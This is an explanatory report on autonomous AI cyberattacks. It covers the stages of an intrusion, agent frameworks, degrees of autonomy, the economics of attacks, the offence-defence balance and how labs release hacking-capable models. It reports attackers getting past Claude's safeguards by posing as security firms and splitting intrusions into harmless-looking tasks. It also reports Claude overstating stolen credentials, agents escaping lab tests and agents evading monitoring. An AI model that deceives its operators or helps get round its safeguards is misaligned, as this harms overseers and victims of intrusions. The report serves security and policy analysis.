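# Autonomous AI cyberattacks and how AI labs handle models that can hack

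## How an intrusion works and where an AI agent fits in

An autonomous AI cyberattack is a break-in to a computer network in which an AI agent chooses and carries out most of the steps and people make only a few of the decisions. The agent is a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, that uses software tools in a loop. It takes an action, reads the result and chooses the next step. For the first few years after ChatGPT appeared, criminals and state hackers used such models mainly to gather information and to write or fix code. In November 2025, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described a spying operation in which the company's own model, Claude, had done most of the hands-on work. A year later, Google's security analysts described a system that turned newly published software fixes into attacks without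 anyone approving the steps (Help Net Security, *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, 2026).

AI labs, the companies that build the most capable models, have to decide which hacking abilities to build, who gets access to them and what to block. Security experts and policymakers disagree about how much difference AI cyberattacks make and what the labs should do about them. Much of that disagreement is about which steps of a break-in the AI performed and which a person did.

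### The stages of a break-in

Suppose a gang wants to steal customer records from a company that makes industrial pumps. The company has 400 employees, a website where dealers place orders, and a file server that holds contracts and drawings. Security people call the whole break-in an intrusion, from choosing the target to the theft or damage at the end.

The gang starts with reconnaissance, listing the machines the firm exposes to the internet and the software on each. The ordering site stands out because it runs an old version of a popular web application.

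Next the gang needs a vulnerability, a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. The web application's maker discovered one a month ago and released a patch, a corrected version of the code, but the pump firm's two IT staff have not installed it. A flaw that has a published fix many systems still lack is called an n-day. A zero-day is a vulnerability with no fix when someone first finds or uses it, so even a diligent firm has nothing to install.

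Patches also help attackers, because anyone can compare the old code with the new and work back to the flaw, as NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* explains. Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, said in Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* that a patch becomes public as soon as the maker releases it but protects customers only after they install it. An n-day is most useful to an attacker during the days or weeks between release and installation.

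The gang gets in with an exploit, which is code or a sequence of steps that takes advantage of a vulnerability. The exploit gives the gang a foothold, meaning it can now run commands on the web server, but only with the ordering site's limited permissions. Intruders often then leave a webshell, a small malicious script that lets them come back later.

The gang's limited rights don't give it access to the customer records, so it looks for a way to gain more privileges, perhaps through a second flaw or a password that an administrator left in a file. With an administrator's rights, it can read everything on the web server, including credentials for other machines. It tries those credentials across the internal network, a step called lateral movement, until one works on the file server. Then it searches the files and copies out the valuable ones. A different gang might encrypt the files and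 demand a ransom.

Real intrusions are rarely this linear. Many begin with a stolen password and need no software flaw. Most attempts along the way fail, and someone has to guess why and try another route. This labour has always limited how many firms one gang can attack at once. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is a review of research guided by a panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. According to the report, full automation would remove this human bottleneck.

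### Agents and attack frameworks

A language model by itself only produces text. To make an agent, a developer wraps the model in ordinary software, called a scaffold, that passes the model's output to tools such as a command line or a web browser and feeds the result back in as new text. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) points out that the scaffold is usually predictable but the model is not, so an agent given the same task twice may take two different routes. Older tools such as vulnerability scanners follow fixed patterns and give mostly the same output each time.

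In CAIRN, an open-source framework that attackers have adopted, agents repeatedly observe the environment, assess what they know, decide what to do and do it, according to Kumari's *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats*. If such an agent attacked the pump firm's ordering site, its first exploit might fail because it was written for a slightly different version of the application. A fixed script would stop there, but the agent would read the error message and revise the exploit, or drop that route and try a password. Kelli Vanderlee, an analyst at Google, told Information Age that agents now explore several attack paths and troubleshoot their own errors in seconds and minutes.

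AI agents do not always recover from their mistakes. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues found that AI systems could not reliably carry out long attack sequences. The systems ran irrelevant commands, lost track of where they were, and got stuck on simple errors until a person stepped in. Anthropic observed a related fault in the 2025 campaign, when Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work. The loop corrects a mistake only if the agent checks the result. A login attempt shows whether credentials work, but a model's own summary of its progress can be wrong, and later steps may then build on the error. The February finding is already dated. Happe and colleagues note that by April the UK's AI Security Institute had seen a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network.

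An attack framework is the system around one or more models that assigns tasks, runs tools and stores results during an intrusion. In the campaign that Anthropic described, the framework broke each attack into small jobs for separate Claude agents, recorded what they found, and moved the operation from one phase to the next. The record let the work resume after a break of days without anyone having to reconstruct what had already been done. The tools were mostly open-source programs that security testers already use, and the attackers had put their own effort into connecting them.

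That is why the number of hacking techniques an attacker uses is a poor measure of how dangerous they are. In the Anthropic study *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) found that the group behind the 2025 campaign used about as many techniques as dozens of attackers they rated medium risk. The scaffolding that chained the techniques together set the group apart. The model matters too, and an attacker can replace it without changing the rest of the system. Happe and colleagues cite a research prototype, cochise, whose reported success improved 16- to 25-fold with the generation of models that arrived around November 2025.

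### Four degrees of autonomy

"AI-powered attack" can mean anything from a chatbot that corrects a script to a system that attacks strangers' computers overnight. To tell these apart, it helps to ask which decisions the AI makes and which people make.

| Degree | What the AI does | What people decide |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Help with single tasks | Answers questions, writes or repairs code | Everything; they carry out the intrusion themselves |
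| 2. Agent steered step by step | Runs tools and completes the step it receives | Each next step |
| 3. Agent with a target and a few approvals | Plans and carries out most stages | The target, and whether to proceed at a few points |
| 4. Pipeline without approvals | Finds flaws and attacks systems that have them | How to build the pipeline and what to point it at |

At degree 1, a member of the gang pastes the exploit's error message into a chatbot and asks what went wrong. At degree 2, he tells an agent to scan the ordering site, reads the result, and tells it what to try next. At degree 3, he gives the agent the pump firm's name and leaves it to work. This degree is modeled on the 2025 campaign, in which people approved the move from reconnaissance to exploitation, the use of stolen credentials, and the choice of data to take. In one sequence that Anthropic described, Claude worked for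 one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. At degree 4, nobody picks the pump firm, which becomes a target because it runs the vulnerable software in the week when a patch comes out.

The start of this report defines an autonomous attack as one at degree 3 or 4, but other writers set different thresholds. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026), which covers weapons that states authorise, limits its term to systems that select their own targets and act without a person approving each engagement. That definition would exclude an intrusion in which someone approves the exploitation of each target.

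The scale measures independence, not skill. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey, also separates the two, but notes that most attempts to grade autonomy rely on tests of capability. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) adapts the levels that engineers use for self-driving cars, from no tools at level 0 to full autonomy at level 5. Its upper levels combine independence with skill. *CAI Fluency* (2025) describes level 5 as an aspiration, an AI that handles every cybersecurity task in all conditions. On the four-degree scale, a crude pipeline that can exploit only easy flaws is still at degree 4, while a highly capable model that answers an expert's questions is at degree 1, even though the expert using it may well be more dangerous than the pipeline.

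An intrusion can also be more autonomous in some stages than in others, which explains some confusing announcements. In September 2026 Google's threat-intelligence group had not yet seen attackers deploy fully autonomous pipelines, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). In November Google published *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived*. But the group's report that same week put sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks three to six months away, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns*. *Google* (2026), from the Greek news site enikos.gr, adds that Google rated the current threat at a stage where AI runs several parts of an attack with at least one human operator.

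These statements are consistent once we look at which steps ran unattended. Google's new case was a framework named exploit_agent, which compared code before and after a patch, drafted an exploit and launched it without approval, so the opening stages were at degree 4. The same server held scripts for later stages, such as exploring a victim's internal network, but their presence does not show that an agent decided when to run them.

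### Dual use

Suppose the pump firm hires a security tester. She maps its public machines, finds the unpatched ordering site, exploits it, gains an administrator's rights, and moves to the file server. This is penetration testing, which differs from a routine vulnerability scan because the tester breaks in. Her steps are nearly the same as the gang's, but she has a contract and an agreed list of machines she may touch, and at the end she writes a report so that the firm can fix what she found.

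Little of that reaches a language model. If she asks why an exploit fails against a certain version of the application, she may type the same words as the thief. Attackers take advantage of this. Anthropic found that the operators in the 2025 campaign told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms and divided the intrusion into jobs that each looked harmless alone. Google has seen attackers pose as students and researchers. Attackers and testers also use some of the same tools. CAIRN and several other frameworks found in real intrusions in 2026 are open-source penetration-testing programs.

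Some requests do make their purpose clear. Almost no testers need working ransomware, and Guru and colleagues distinguish such prohibited work from the many activities that attackers and defenders share. A long record of activity can also reveal a purpose that isn't clear from a single request. Anthropic eventually detected the 2025 campaign because of its sustained activity. Requiring a human to approve the agent's actions does not solve the problem. Happe and colleagues argue that an approval step lets a well-meaning operator prevent an accident but does not stop a criminal, who will approve the attack.

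Security researchers have argued for decades over whether to publish flaws at once, which forces vendors to act, or to warn the vendor privately and wait for a patch. In 2013, governments amended the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement, to treat intrusion software like a weapon. Researchers and vendors protested that this would obstruct the ordinary cross-border sharing of vulnerabilities, and the United States declined to implement the amendment as first written. Private disclosure is harder to apply to AI agents. Someone who writes an exploit for one flaw can hold it back until the vendor has fixed that flaw, but Happe and colleagues observe that the developer of a general hacking agent has no particular vendor to warn.

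### Who produces the evidence

AI labs can see the AI's part in an intrusion most closely, because they can read what a user asked and what the model did. They can do this only on their own services, and Anthropic acknowledges that it sees only the use of Claude. No lab can monitor an attacker who runs an open-weight model, which is one whose parameters the developer has published.

The cases that labs publish are also a selected sample. Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned between March 2025 and March 2026, choosing those the company knew enough about to classify their techniques. Of these, 69% had sought help with developing attack tools and 6.5% had used Claude for lateral movement. Those figures cover only attackers whom Anthropic caught, and may leave out more skilled ones. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% to 56% between the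 two halves of the year, though the researchers acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. A lab also has a commercial interest in looking vigilant and in making its models seem powerful, and Anthropic ended its report on the 2025 campaign by arguing for the use of Claude in defence. But it was also reporting that its own product had broken into other people's networks, which a company seems unlikely to invent.

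Threat-intelligence teams study attacks through evidence from victims and attackers' servers. Google's group draws on investigations by Mandiant, its incident-response arm, on its tracking of known groups, and on the defences of Google's own platforms. It can see this evidence whichever model the attacker used, but it often has to infer the AI's role from traces. NDTV notes that Google did not establish that any exploit written by the exploit_agent framework had led to the stolen data on the server. Google also sells security products, and its announcement moves within three short paragraphs from describing a hacker that never sleeps to a product called Google AI Threat Defense.

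Government testing institutes, chiefly the UK's AI Security Institute, measure what a model can do on a cyber range, a simulated network built for practising or testing intrusions. They control the conditions and sell nothing, though they need the labs' cooperation to test a model before its release. Their results do not show what attackers actually do, and can overstate or understate a model's ability. Bengio and colleagues warn that most evaluations test isolated skills, and that success at analysing source code does not reliably carry over to targets whose code the attacker cannot see. They also report that outsiders using better scaffolds have found more hacking ability in some models than pre-release tests had.

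Police can seize machines and compel records, but they publish little while a case is open, and they issue public warnings mainly to get firms to act. Help Net Security reported that the FBI issued an alert on 13 November 2026 about ARTEX, another open-source testing framework, which attackers had used since at least August against organisations in finance, government, healthcare and other sectors. Such an alert is good evidence that attackers are using the tool, but much weaker evidence of how far it ran by itself.

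The hardest thing to measure is uplift, or how much more an attacker can do with a model than without it. Bengio and colleagues consider it well established that criminal and state-backed groups use AI, but uncertain how this affects the number and severity of attacks, because a rise in recorded attacks may come from AI, better detection, or something else.

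## Three views of what autonomous attacks change

Because uplift is hard to measure, security experts reason about autonomous attacks from economics, past break-ins and their own work, and they reach different conclusions. Some call autonomy a turning point because an attacker no longer needs much skill, labour or time for each extra target. Others see a faster version of an old problem, in which attackers still get in through unpatched software and stolen passwords, and the usual defences still keep them out. A third group expects defenders to eventually gain more than attackers, because AI will help them find and fix flaws in their own software, but only after some dangerous years.

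Many people hold parts of more than one view. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat-intelligence group, said in May that "the era of AI-driven vulnerability and exploitation is already here", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In November he said that attackers were exploiting known weaknesses much faster and on a larger scale, not necessarily using new methods, as Khaama Press reported. Both statements can be true, and much of the argument is about whether speed and scale alone amount to a turning point.

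### When an attack pays

A simple rule from the economics of crime makes the disagreement easier to follow. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, describe it this way: an attacker who wants money will not launch an attack that costs more than it is likely to bring in. In symbols, an attack pays when

chance of success × gain > cost.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the gang thinks it has a 5% chance of stealing the pump company's customer records, which would earn it $50,000. Its expected gain is $2,500. If the attempt takes $10,000 worth of a skilled hacker's time, the gang would lose $7,500 on average, so it leaves the firm alone. If an agent can make the same attempt for $50 in computing costs, the gang would make an average profit of $2,450. The firm is now worth attacking, even though its security is no worse and its records are no more valuable.

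On the same figures, the gang can break even with an agent that rarely succeeds. It needs a 20% chance of success when an attempt costs $10,000, but only 0.1% when an attempt costs $50.

Murphy and Stone add two factors that the rule leaves out. There are far fewer trained attackers than vulnerable companies, so even a profitable target may be safe for years. Attackers also fear arrest, so they may pass up attacks that would make money. Murphy and Stone expect AI to reduce that fear, because investigators identify attackers partly through human habits, such as reusing malware or working at certain hours, and an agent need not show its operator's habits.

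The rule fits criminals better than spies. An intelligence service may spend a great deal to break into one ministry's network and will never sell what it finds. Cheap attempts matter less to it than a high chance of success against a particular target.

### A turning point for attackers

People who see a turning point think that the cost of carrying out attacks has fallen sharply. Shortly before it disclosed the 2025 espionage campaign, Anthropic argued that cybersecurity had reached an inflection point at which models had become useful to both attackers and defenders, citing tests in which cyber capabilities had doubled in six months. After the campaign, it wrote that attackers with the right setup could use agents to "do the work of entire teams of experienced hackers". It added that less experienced groups with fewer resources could now potentially carry out large-scale attacks.

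The two claims differ because a skilled group that needs fewer hackers saves labour, while an unskilled group that can now run a large campaign gains an ability it lacked. The 2025 case supports the claim about labour. It is weak evidence about novices, because Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The FBI has since made the claim about novices directly, writing that the ARTEX framework lets people with "minimal technical expertise" run complex operations against many targets at once. Its post, which appears in ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026), gives no figure for how many such people have succeeded.

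Google's argument is mostly about speed. When it announced "the era of autonomous attacks" in November 2026, it said that "Defending against machine-speed threats at human speed isn't feasible." Its analyst Kelli Vanderlee told Information Age that attackers' use of language models in real intrusions was a "critical inflection point for defenders", and that the gain in speed and scale "fundamentally alters traditional intrusion dynamics". Palo Alto Networks, another large security company, had made claims at least as strong that summer. Kapko (2026), in *Unit 42 warns AI has shifted balance of power*, reported that the company's threat-intelligence team thought the advantage had moved from defenders to attackers and that organisations were unprepared for what was coming.

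The most complete argument comes from an academic paper, *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026). It begins with the shortage of skilled people, which used to leave attackers with two options. They could assign their experts to a few rich targets, or they could run a crude automated tool against thousands. Defenders came to rely on this, and a firm could assume that nobody would design an attack specifically for it unless it was unusually valuable.

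Zhuo and colleagues think agents undermine that assumption at two stages of an attack. The first is writing the exploit. This takes about as much work for a program with forty users as for one with forty million, so attackers have concentrated on popular software. If an agent does the work cheaply, little-known programs become worth attacking too. The second stage comes after the break-in. Criminals have favoured ransomware partly because it works in much the same way on every victim, whereas finding each victim's most valuable files took too long. An agent can read the documents, images and recordings on a network and identify what would hurt that victim most. Attackers would then gain more from each attack as well as spend less on it.

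In March, Otto (2026) interviewed Kevin Mandia and Alex Stamos for *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'*. Mandia, who founded the security firm Mandiant and now runs an AI security company called Armadin, described the speed of AI attacks. He said that Armadin's own agents work in hundreds of threads at once, while a human intruder types a command and waits for the result. Stamos, a former security chief at several large technology companies, was more worried about skill. He said that once Chinese open-source models match the leading American ones of early 2026, "every 19-year-old in St. Petersburg" will be able to do what elite vulnerability researchers do.

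Zhuo and colleagues consider the objection that attackers need to be reliable and quiet, and may not want to depend on a system that makes things up. Anthropic called Claude's invented credentials an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Zhuo and colleagues reply that phishing kits and exploit frameworks were also unreliable at first, and criminals used them anyway because they were profitable at scale. Agents can also lower an attacker's costs without replacing people completely, by taking over only the scanning and the search for flaws.

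This reply holds only when a failed attempt does the attacker little harm. A failed attempt costs a criminal who tries ten thousand strangers' websites little more than the computing fee, but a spy who wants one particular network may alert the defenders with a clumsy attempt and ruin months of preparation. Craig Costello, the computer scientist quoted earlier, made a similar distinction when he told Information Age that well-resourced states keep an advantage in long, targeted operations, while AI lowers the barriers for everyday criminals. The case for a turning point is therefore strongest for mass crime against ordinary organisations.

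### An old problem that has sped up

The report in which Google announced its first fully automated exploitation also summarized the opposing view. "The mechanics of the intrusions remain the same," Google's analysts wrote in a passage quoted by Help Net Security, giving stolen credentials and unpatched systems as examples. Infosecurity Magazine adds that the frameworks in use found and exploited low-complexity flaws. Hultquist's own list of what mattered in the report, carried by enikos.gr, includes no new way into a computer. He lists the speed at which attackers exploit n-days, the scale that agent frameworks give them, and the theft of access to AI models, which gives them more scale.

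Some researchers doubted from the start that much had changed. In November 2025, Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* quoted several of them on Anthropic's report. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, thought the campaign looked more like "advanced automation than true autonomy", and that attackers could have got similar efficiencies from existing frameworks and scripts. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University pointed out that state-backed groups had automated parts of their work for years. He found much of the story plausible but probably overstated.

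Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, agreed with the sceptics that the attacks themselves were "trivial", but he thought they had overlooked what was new, which was that the AI largely ran the sequence by itself. Events over the following year support Wilkes more than Mitrokotsa on this point. She doubted that an AI could chain the phases of an attack without a person checking its work, and exploit_agent's operator has since left it to do so. Her doubt about reliability still has some force, though, because Google has not shown that the exploits worked.

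Google's own analysts were calm until recently. In October 2025 a member of its threat-intelligence group wrote in The Cipher Brief's *AI-Powered Adversaries Require AI-Driven Defenses* that most of what attackers did with AI was possible before, by other means or "with sufficient resources". Attackers could edit a photograph, pay a translator, or learn a skill "the old fashioned way". In its annual report in March 2026, Mandiant did not consider 2025 the year in which breaches were the direct result of AI, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook*. In September, Google's research still described an incremental shift, according to SecurityBrief Asia.

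The words "with sufficient resources" show how close the two camps are. Both agree that a patient attacker with enough money could already do most of these things. Those who see a turning point reply that the need for resources was the only protection, and that a method only a few could afford becomes a different problem once almost anyone can use it.

The sceptics' more practical argument is about defence. If attackers use known flaws, fixes exist, and a firm that installs them stops both machines and people from using those flaws. Suppose the pump company's IT staff install patches on the day of release and require a second proof of identity at every login, and that this lowers the gang's chance of success from 5% to 0.05%. The expected gain drops to $25, so the gang loses money even with a $50 agent. The sceptics dispute the chance of success, and on this arithmetic they are right that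 ordinary precautions can make a cheap attack unprofitable.

By the same arithmetic, the firm has to keep the agent's chance of success below 0.1%, whereas below 20% was enough against a human hacker. The defences that worked before still work, but a firm may need to make them two hundred times as effective, and many organisations have failed for decades to follow the advice to patch their systems and protect their passwords. Hultquist told Google's readers that defenders will also have to adopt AI agents of their own or "risk falling behind".

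Defenders can still detect an intruder after the break-in. Google observed that current frameworks "trade stealth for velocity" and leave recognisable traces in network traffic and code. Sally Vincent, a researcher at the security company Exabeam, told Infosecurity Magazine that defenders can look for unfamiliar tools, unusual access to data and sudden changes in the volume of activity. These signs can reveal even an intruder who has logged in with a valid password. Google expects the frameworks to become stealthier. Mandia claims that Armadin's agents can already evade the monitoring software on individual machines in under an hour, and that they can slow to human speed to avoid triggering alarms. His company has an interest in making these claims, though it is also in a position to know what its agents can do.

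The best-known security professionals who argue that established controls still work were mostly responding to a different fear, that AI could take control of everything or of the entire internet. Johnson (2026) interviewed and quoted several of them in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* in September, after agents had escaped from AI labs' own tests. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security firm SentinelOne rejected the inference from "AI is going to be able to hack everything" to AI controlling everything. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents could assemble a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, able to take over the entire internet. Ciaran Martin, who used to run the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, called this "not a credible warning" because Amodei had not explained how the exploits would work, how the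 botnet would survive, or how it would escape the police.

A criminal gang doesn't need to take over the internet, so these remarks don't refute the economic argument. Martin's method of asking what has to go right after the first successful exploit is still useful for judging it. Getting paid is a large part of what has to go right for the gang, and the example so far has left it out.

Suppose the gang launches 10,000 attempts at its original 5% success rate and gets into 500 firms. Someone must then threaten each victim, negotiate and move the money, or find a buyer for the data. If the gang's people can handle 20 victims a month, the first 400 attempts give them a full month's work, and the other 480 break-ins earn nothing for now. Each attack still looks profitable on its own, but the shortage of people limits how many victims the gang can extort or sell data from.

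The WannaCry attack of 2017 spread widely but earned little. Murphy and Stone report that this self-spreading ransomware hit hundreds of thousands of computers and caused more than $4 billion in losses, yet victims sent the attackers only about $250,000. The example is imperfect because investigators attributed the attack to North Korea, whose motive remains unclear, and because a security researcher, Marcus Hutchins, cut it short. It also shows that attacks can do great harm even when they earn little, since victims lost about $16,000 for every dollar paid in ransom. If Zhuo and colleagues are right that agents can sort stolen files and tailor demands to each victim, part of the work of making money from break-ins, the last task left to humans, may also be automated.

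Palo Alto Networks, Armadin and Google all sell protection against the attacks they warn about. SentinelOne, where Guerrero-Saade works, also sells such protection, so commercial interest does not distinguish those who are alarmed from those who are not.

### Defenders gain in the end

Whether AI helps attackers more than defenders is a question about the offence-defence balance, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) defines as the relative advantage between attackers and defenders. When the balance shifts towards defence, harm becomes less likely and less severe. The idea comes from military studies, where it has several meanings. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists some of them, including how much damage attacks do, how vulnerable each side is, and how difficult it is to attack and defend. These measures can conflict. If AI led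 to fewer successful break-ins but much worse ones, attackers would be losing by one measure and winning by another. The paper suggests that asking which side cyberspace favours may not be useful, and recommends asking whether and how AI will shift the balance.

The theoretical case for defenders comes mainly from Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe's 2019 paper, "How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?", on what happens when both sides invest more. According to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), they found that greater investment probably favours the attacker with some weapons, such as missiles. For software, according to Murphy and Stone's summary, extra investment tends to help attackers when both sides are investing little and defenders when both are investing a lot.

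Two features of software produce this result. First, an attacker can use any flaw that the defender has not found and fixed. When both sides search only a little, they will mostly find different flaws, so the attacker's will stay open. Second, a given version of a program contains a finite number of flaws, so a defender who searches hard enough can in principle find and fix them all, leaving the attacker none to use.

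A small calculation with made-up numbers shows the pattern. A program has 100 flaws, the attacker and the defender search it separately, and each side has the same chance s of finding any given flaw. The defender fixes everything it finds. The number of flaws that only the attacker knows about is then, on average,

100 × s × (1 − s).

When the attacker and the defender each find 10% of 100 flaws, the attacker has 9 to use. When better tools raise this to 50% for both, the attacker has 25. At 90% the number falls back to 9, and at 99% it is about 1. Equal improvements on both sides therefore help the attacker at first but eventually leave almost no flaws to use.

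Those who expect defenders to win therefore also dispute the chance of success in the gang's calculation, but over a longer period. They can accept that the chance is rising now, but expect it to fall later for all attackers as AI removes the software flaws that attacks depend on.

Defenders have some advantages that the calculation leaves out by treating the two sides as equals. A software maker has the full source code and can search it for flaws before release, when no attacker can reach the program. If both sides use similar AI models, they will tend to find the same flaws, which favours whoever looks first. Defenders also decide which systems to run and can watch everything that happens on them. Murphy and Stone, who are otherwise pessimistic, expect defenders eventually to gain a "decisive advantage" in spotting intruders, because an attacker has to do something noticeable to steal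 or destroy anything.

The legal scholar Peter Swire made a related argument about openness long before these models existed. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) describes his view that publishing software code helps defenders more than hackers, because flaws are hard to keep secret anyway and knowledge of them prompts programmers to fix them. An army has no such reason to publish a map of its minefields, because outsiders can teach it little about them. Anthropic gives a similar reason for continuing to release models that people have misused. It argues that the abilities that help attackers are also crucial for defence.

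The weak point is the assumption that the stock of flaws shrinks. A removed flaw normally stays removed, but programs keep changing. Murphy and Stone note that new features, updates from suppliers and even security fixes can introduce new flaws. A fix can also point attackers to similar mistakes nearby. In 2025 Microsoft patched a flaw in SharePoint, its file-sharing product, and within days Chinese state hackers were using a similar one that Microsoft had not yet fixed. The defenders' advantage therefore depends on AI removing flaws faster than programmers and their AI coding tools add new ones.

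Even the optimists' view includes a middle stage in which attackers hold the most usable flaws. Mandia told Otto that attackers had an advantage "in the near term" and predicted "a perfect storm for offense over the next year or two". Stamos expected at least two or three years of upheaval. He said that AI companies' models had found thousands of flaws that the companies lacked the capacity to verify or patch.

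Stamos also raised a possibility that would undermine the optimistic theory. Much of the world's basic software is written in older programming languages in which certain memory errors are easy to make. He said that none of it might be secure against a sufficiently good bug-finding machine. The number of flaws would be finite but too large to fix one at a time, so the industry would have to rebuild that software, which he said nobody is doing.

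### Organisations that cannot keep up

Murphy and Stone mainly object that theories of the balance usually assume a defender who responds. Google may well use AI to search and repair all the software it relies on, but the pump company has two IT staff and other priorities. Murphy and Stone call such firms trailing-edge organisations, which run old software, understaff security and take a long time to install patches. Murphy and Stone cite a UK government survey in which only 40% of businesses used two-factor authentication and only 19% had given any staff cybersecurity training in the past year.

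This neglect made some sense, because a small firm with nothing especially valuable could guess that no skilled hacker would spend $10,000 worth of time on it. Each year without an attack seemed to confirm the guess. Murphy and Stone call this a form of security by obscurity. It depended on the cost of attacking, which the firm did not control. When that cost falls to $50, the firm loses this protection, and nothing changes inside the firm to warn anyone.

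In the calculation with 100 flaws, suppose the pump company installs only half of the software maker's fixes. If the maker and the attacker each find 10% of the flaws, the attacker has 9.5 to use against the pump company and 9 to use against a firm that installs every fix. If they each find 99%, the attacker has about 50 to use against the pump company and about 1 to use against the other firm. As AI improves on both sides, careful firms therefore become much safer, but careless ones become easier to break into, and for them the dangerous middle period does not end.

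Large companies can fall behind in the same way. In March 2017 the makers of Apache Struts, a tool for building websites, announced a serious flaw in it. Equifax, an American credit-reporting company, received a government warning and patched its systems within days, except for one old web application that its staff had missed. Attackers broke in through that application in May and took records on about 148 million Americans. Equifax took 76 days to notice. Internal auditors had recommended automatic patching and an accurate list of the company's equipment years earlier, but Equifax had not followed the advice.

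Murphy and Stone accept that AI could have helped. A system that reads network traffic and keeps an inventory up to date might well have found the forgotten application. They also expect AI review to reduce flaws in new code, which will benefit firms that buy software without any special effort on their part. Hindustan Times adds that automatic updates help, though companies still have to do much of the work.

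They doubt that this will soon reach the firms that need it. Software makers already fix most reported flaws fairly promptly, so fixing them faster does little for customers who take months to install the fix. Firms mostly run existing code, and in August 2025, when they wrote, AI was much worse at reworking existing code than at writing new code. Every firm's network is different, so monitoring systems are expensive to adapt. Fixes can also reach some equipment late or never. After Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in a widely used encryption library, makers of industrial controllers and other devices took weeks to pass the fix on to their customers, and some never did because they had gone out of business.

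Murphy and Stone think a firm that waits for an attack before spending on security would fare badly if attacks rose everywhere at once, because too few security specialists would be available and modernising old systems takes years. An attack can also harm people outside the firm. When ransomware hit Colonial Pipeline in 2021, drivers across the American South began panic-buying petrol. The WannaCry attack disrupted Britain's National Health Service. A firm has no financial reason to consider harm to people who are not its customers.

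These arguments are persuasive about slow repair, for which Equifax and Heartbleed are good evidence, but less conclusive about the predicted surge in attacks. Murphy and Stone derive the surge from the falling cost of an attempt. It would be smaller than they expect if gangs run short of people to collect the money, or if automatic updates and online services handle patching for small firms. They also admit that one case study doesn't prove a general trend. Still, their paper gives reason to doubt any simple answer about who wins, since AI could make Google safer and the pump company less safe in the same year.

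### The facts in dispute

Most people in this argument would change their minds if certain facts turned out differently, including how much agents can do without help. A cheap attack is worth attempting only if such attacks sometimes succeed. Sceptics who trust ordinary precautions are assuming that agents mostly exploit easy, known flaws and are easy to detect. That trust is misplaced if agents can reliably get through a well-run network without setting off alarms. But if agents still need a person whenever something unexpected happens, the $50 attack on the pump company is partly unrealistic.

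The behaviour of real attackers has to be studied separately from the capability of their tools, because criminals may ignore a powerful tool or do great harm with a poor one. A change in who attacks and whom they target would be more informative than an increase in attacks, which would fit both a turning point and a faster version of the old problem. Those who see a turning point expect unskilled people to run campaigns that used to need experts, and expect attacks on victims that nobody would previously have bothered with. If the problem has only sped up, the same groups should be attacking the same sorts of target in less time.

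Defenders' hopes depend on how fast software gets repaired, from the discovery of a flaw to the installation of the fix on the last machine. AI has most visibly sped up the discovery of flaws, which also helps attackers unless the later steps keep pace. At the pump company, two people handle those later steps, and they were already a month behind.

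## Four views of what labs should build and release

An AI lab that has trained a model good at finding and exploiting flaws has to decide who may use it, knowing that firms like the pump company will be slow to install fixes for the flaws it finds. It could give the model to a few important defenders first. It could check the identities of many users and admit everyone who passes. It could publish the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can run and inspect it. Or it could try to avoid having such a model by leaving the hacking skill out of training, removing it afterwards, or slowing down until it knows how to contain the skill.

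Companies often combine these views. OpenAI vets the users who get its least restricted models and has also signed a letter supporting open weights. Anthropic keeps its best hacking models for vetted users and has tried to limit the hacking skill of the models it sells to everyone.

### Selected defenders first

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to release the model to the general public. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the model could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training had asked it for an exploit overnight and found a working one the next morning. Anthropic instead gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other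 organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could search their own code and the open-source code they rely on for vulnerabilities (*Project Glasswing*, 2026).

Anthropic assumed that such models would spread whatever it did. Its researcher Logan Graham expected other companies to release similar ones within 6 to 18 months, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). Carlini and colleagues share the view that defenders will gain in the end, and point to fuzzers, programs that feed software random input until something crashes. Fuzzers did help attackers find flaws faster, as some people had feared, but they are now also a standard way to secure open-source software. Until defenders gain the advantage, attackers could benefit more from the new models if labs release them carelessly. A head start with the models lets the makers of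 widely used software fix flaws before attackers can find them as easily.

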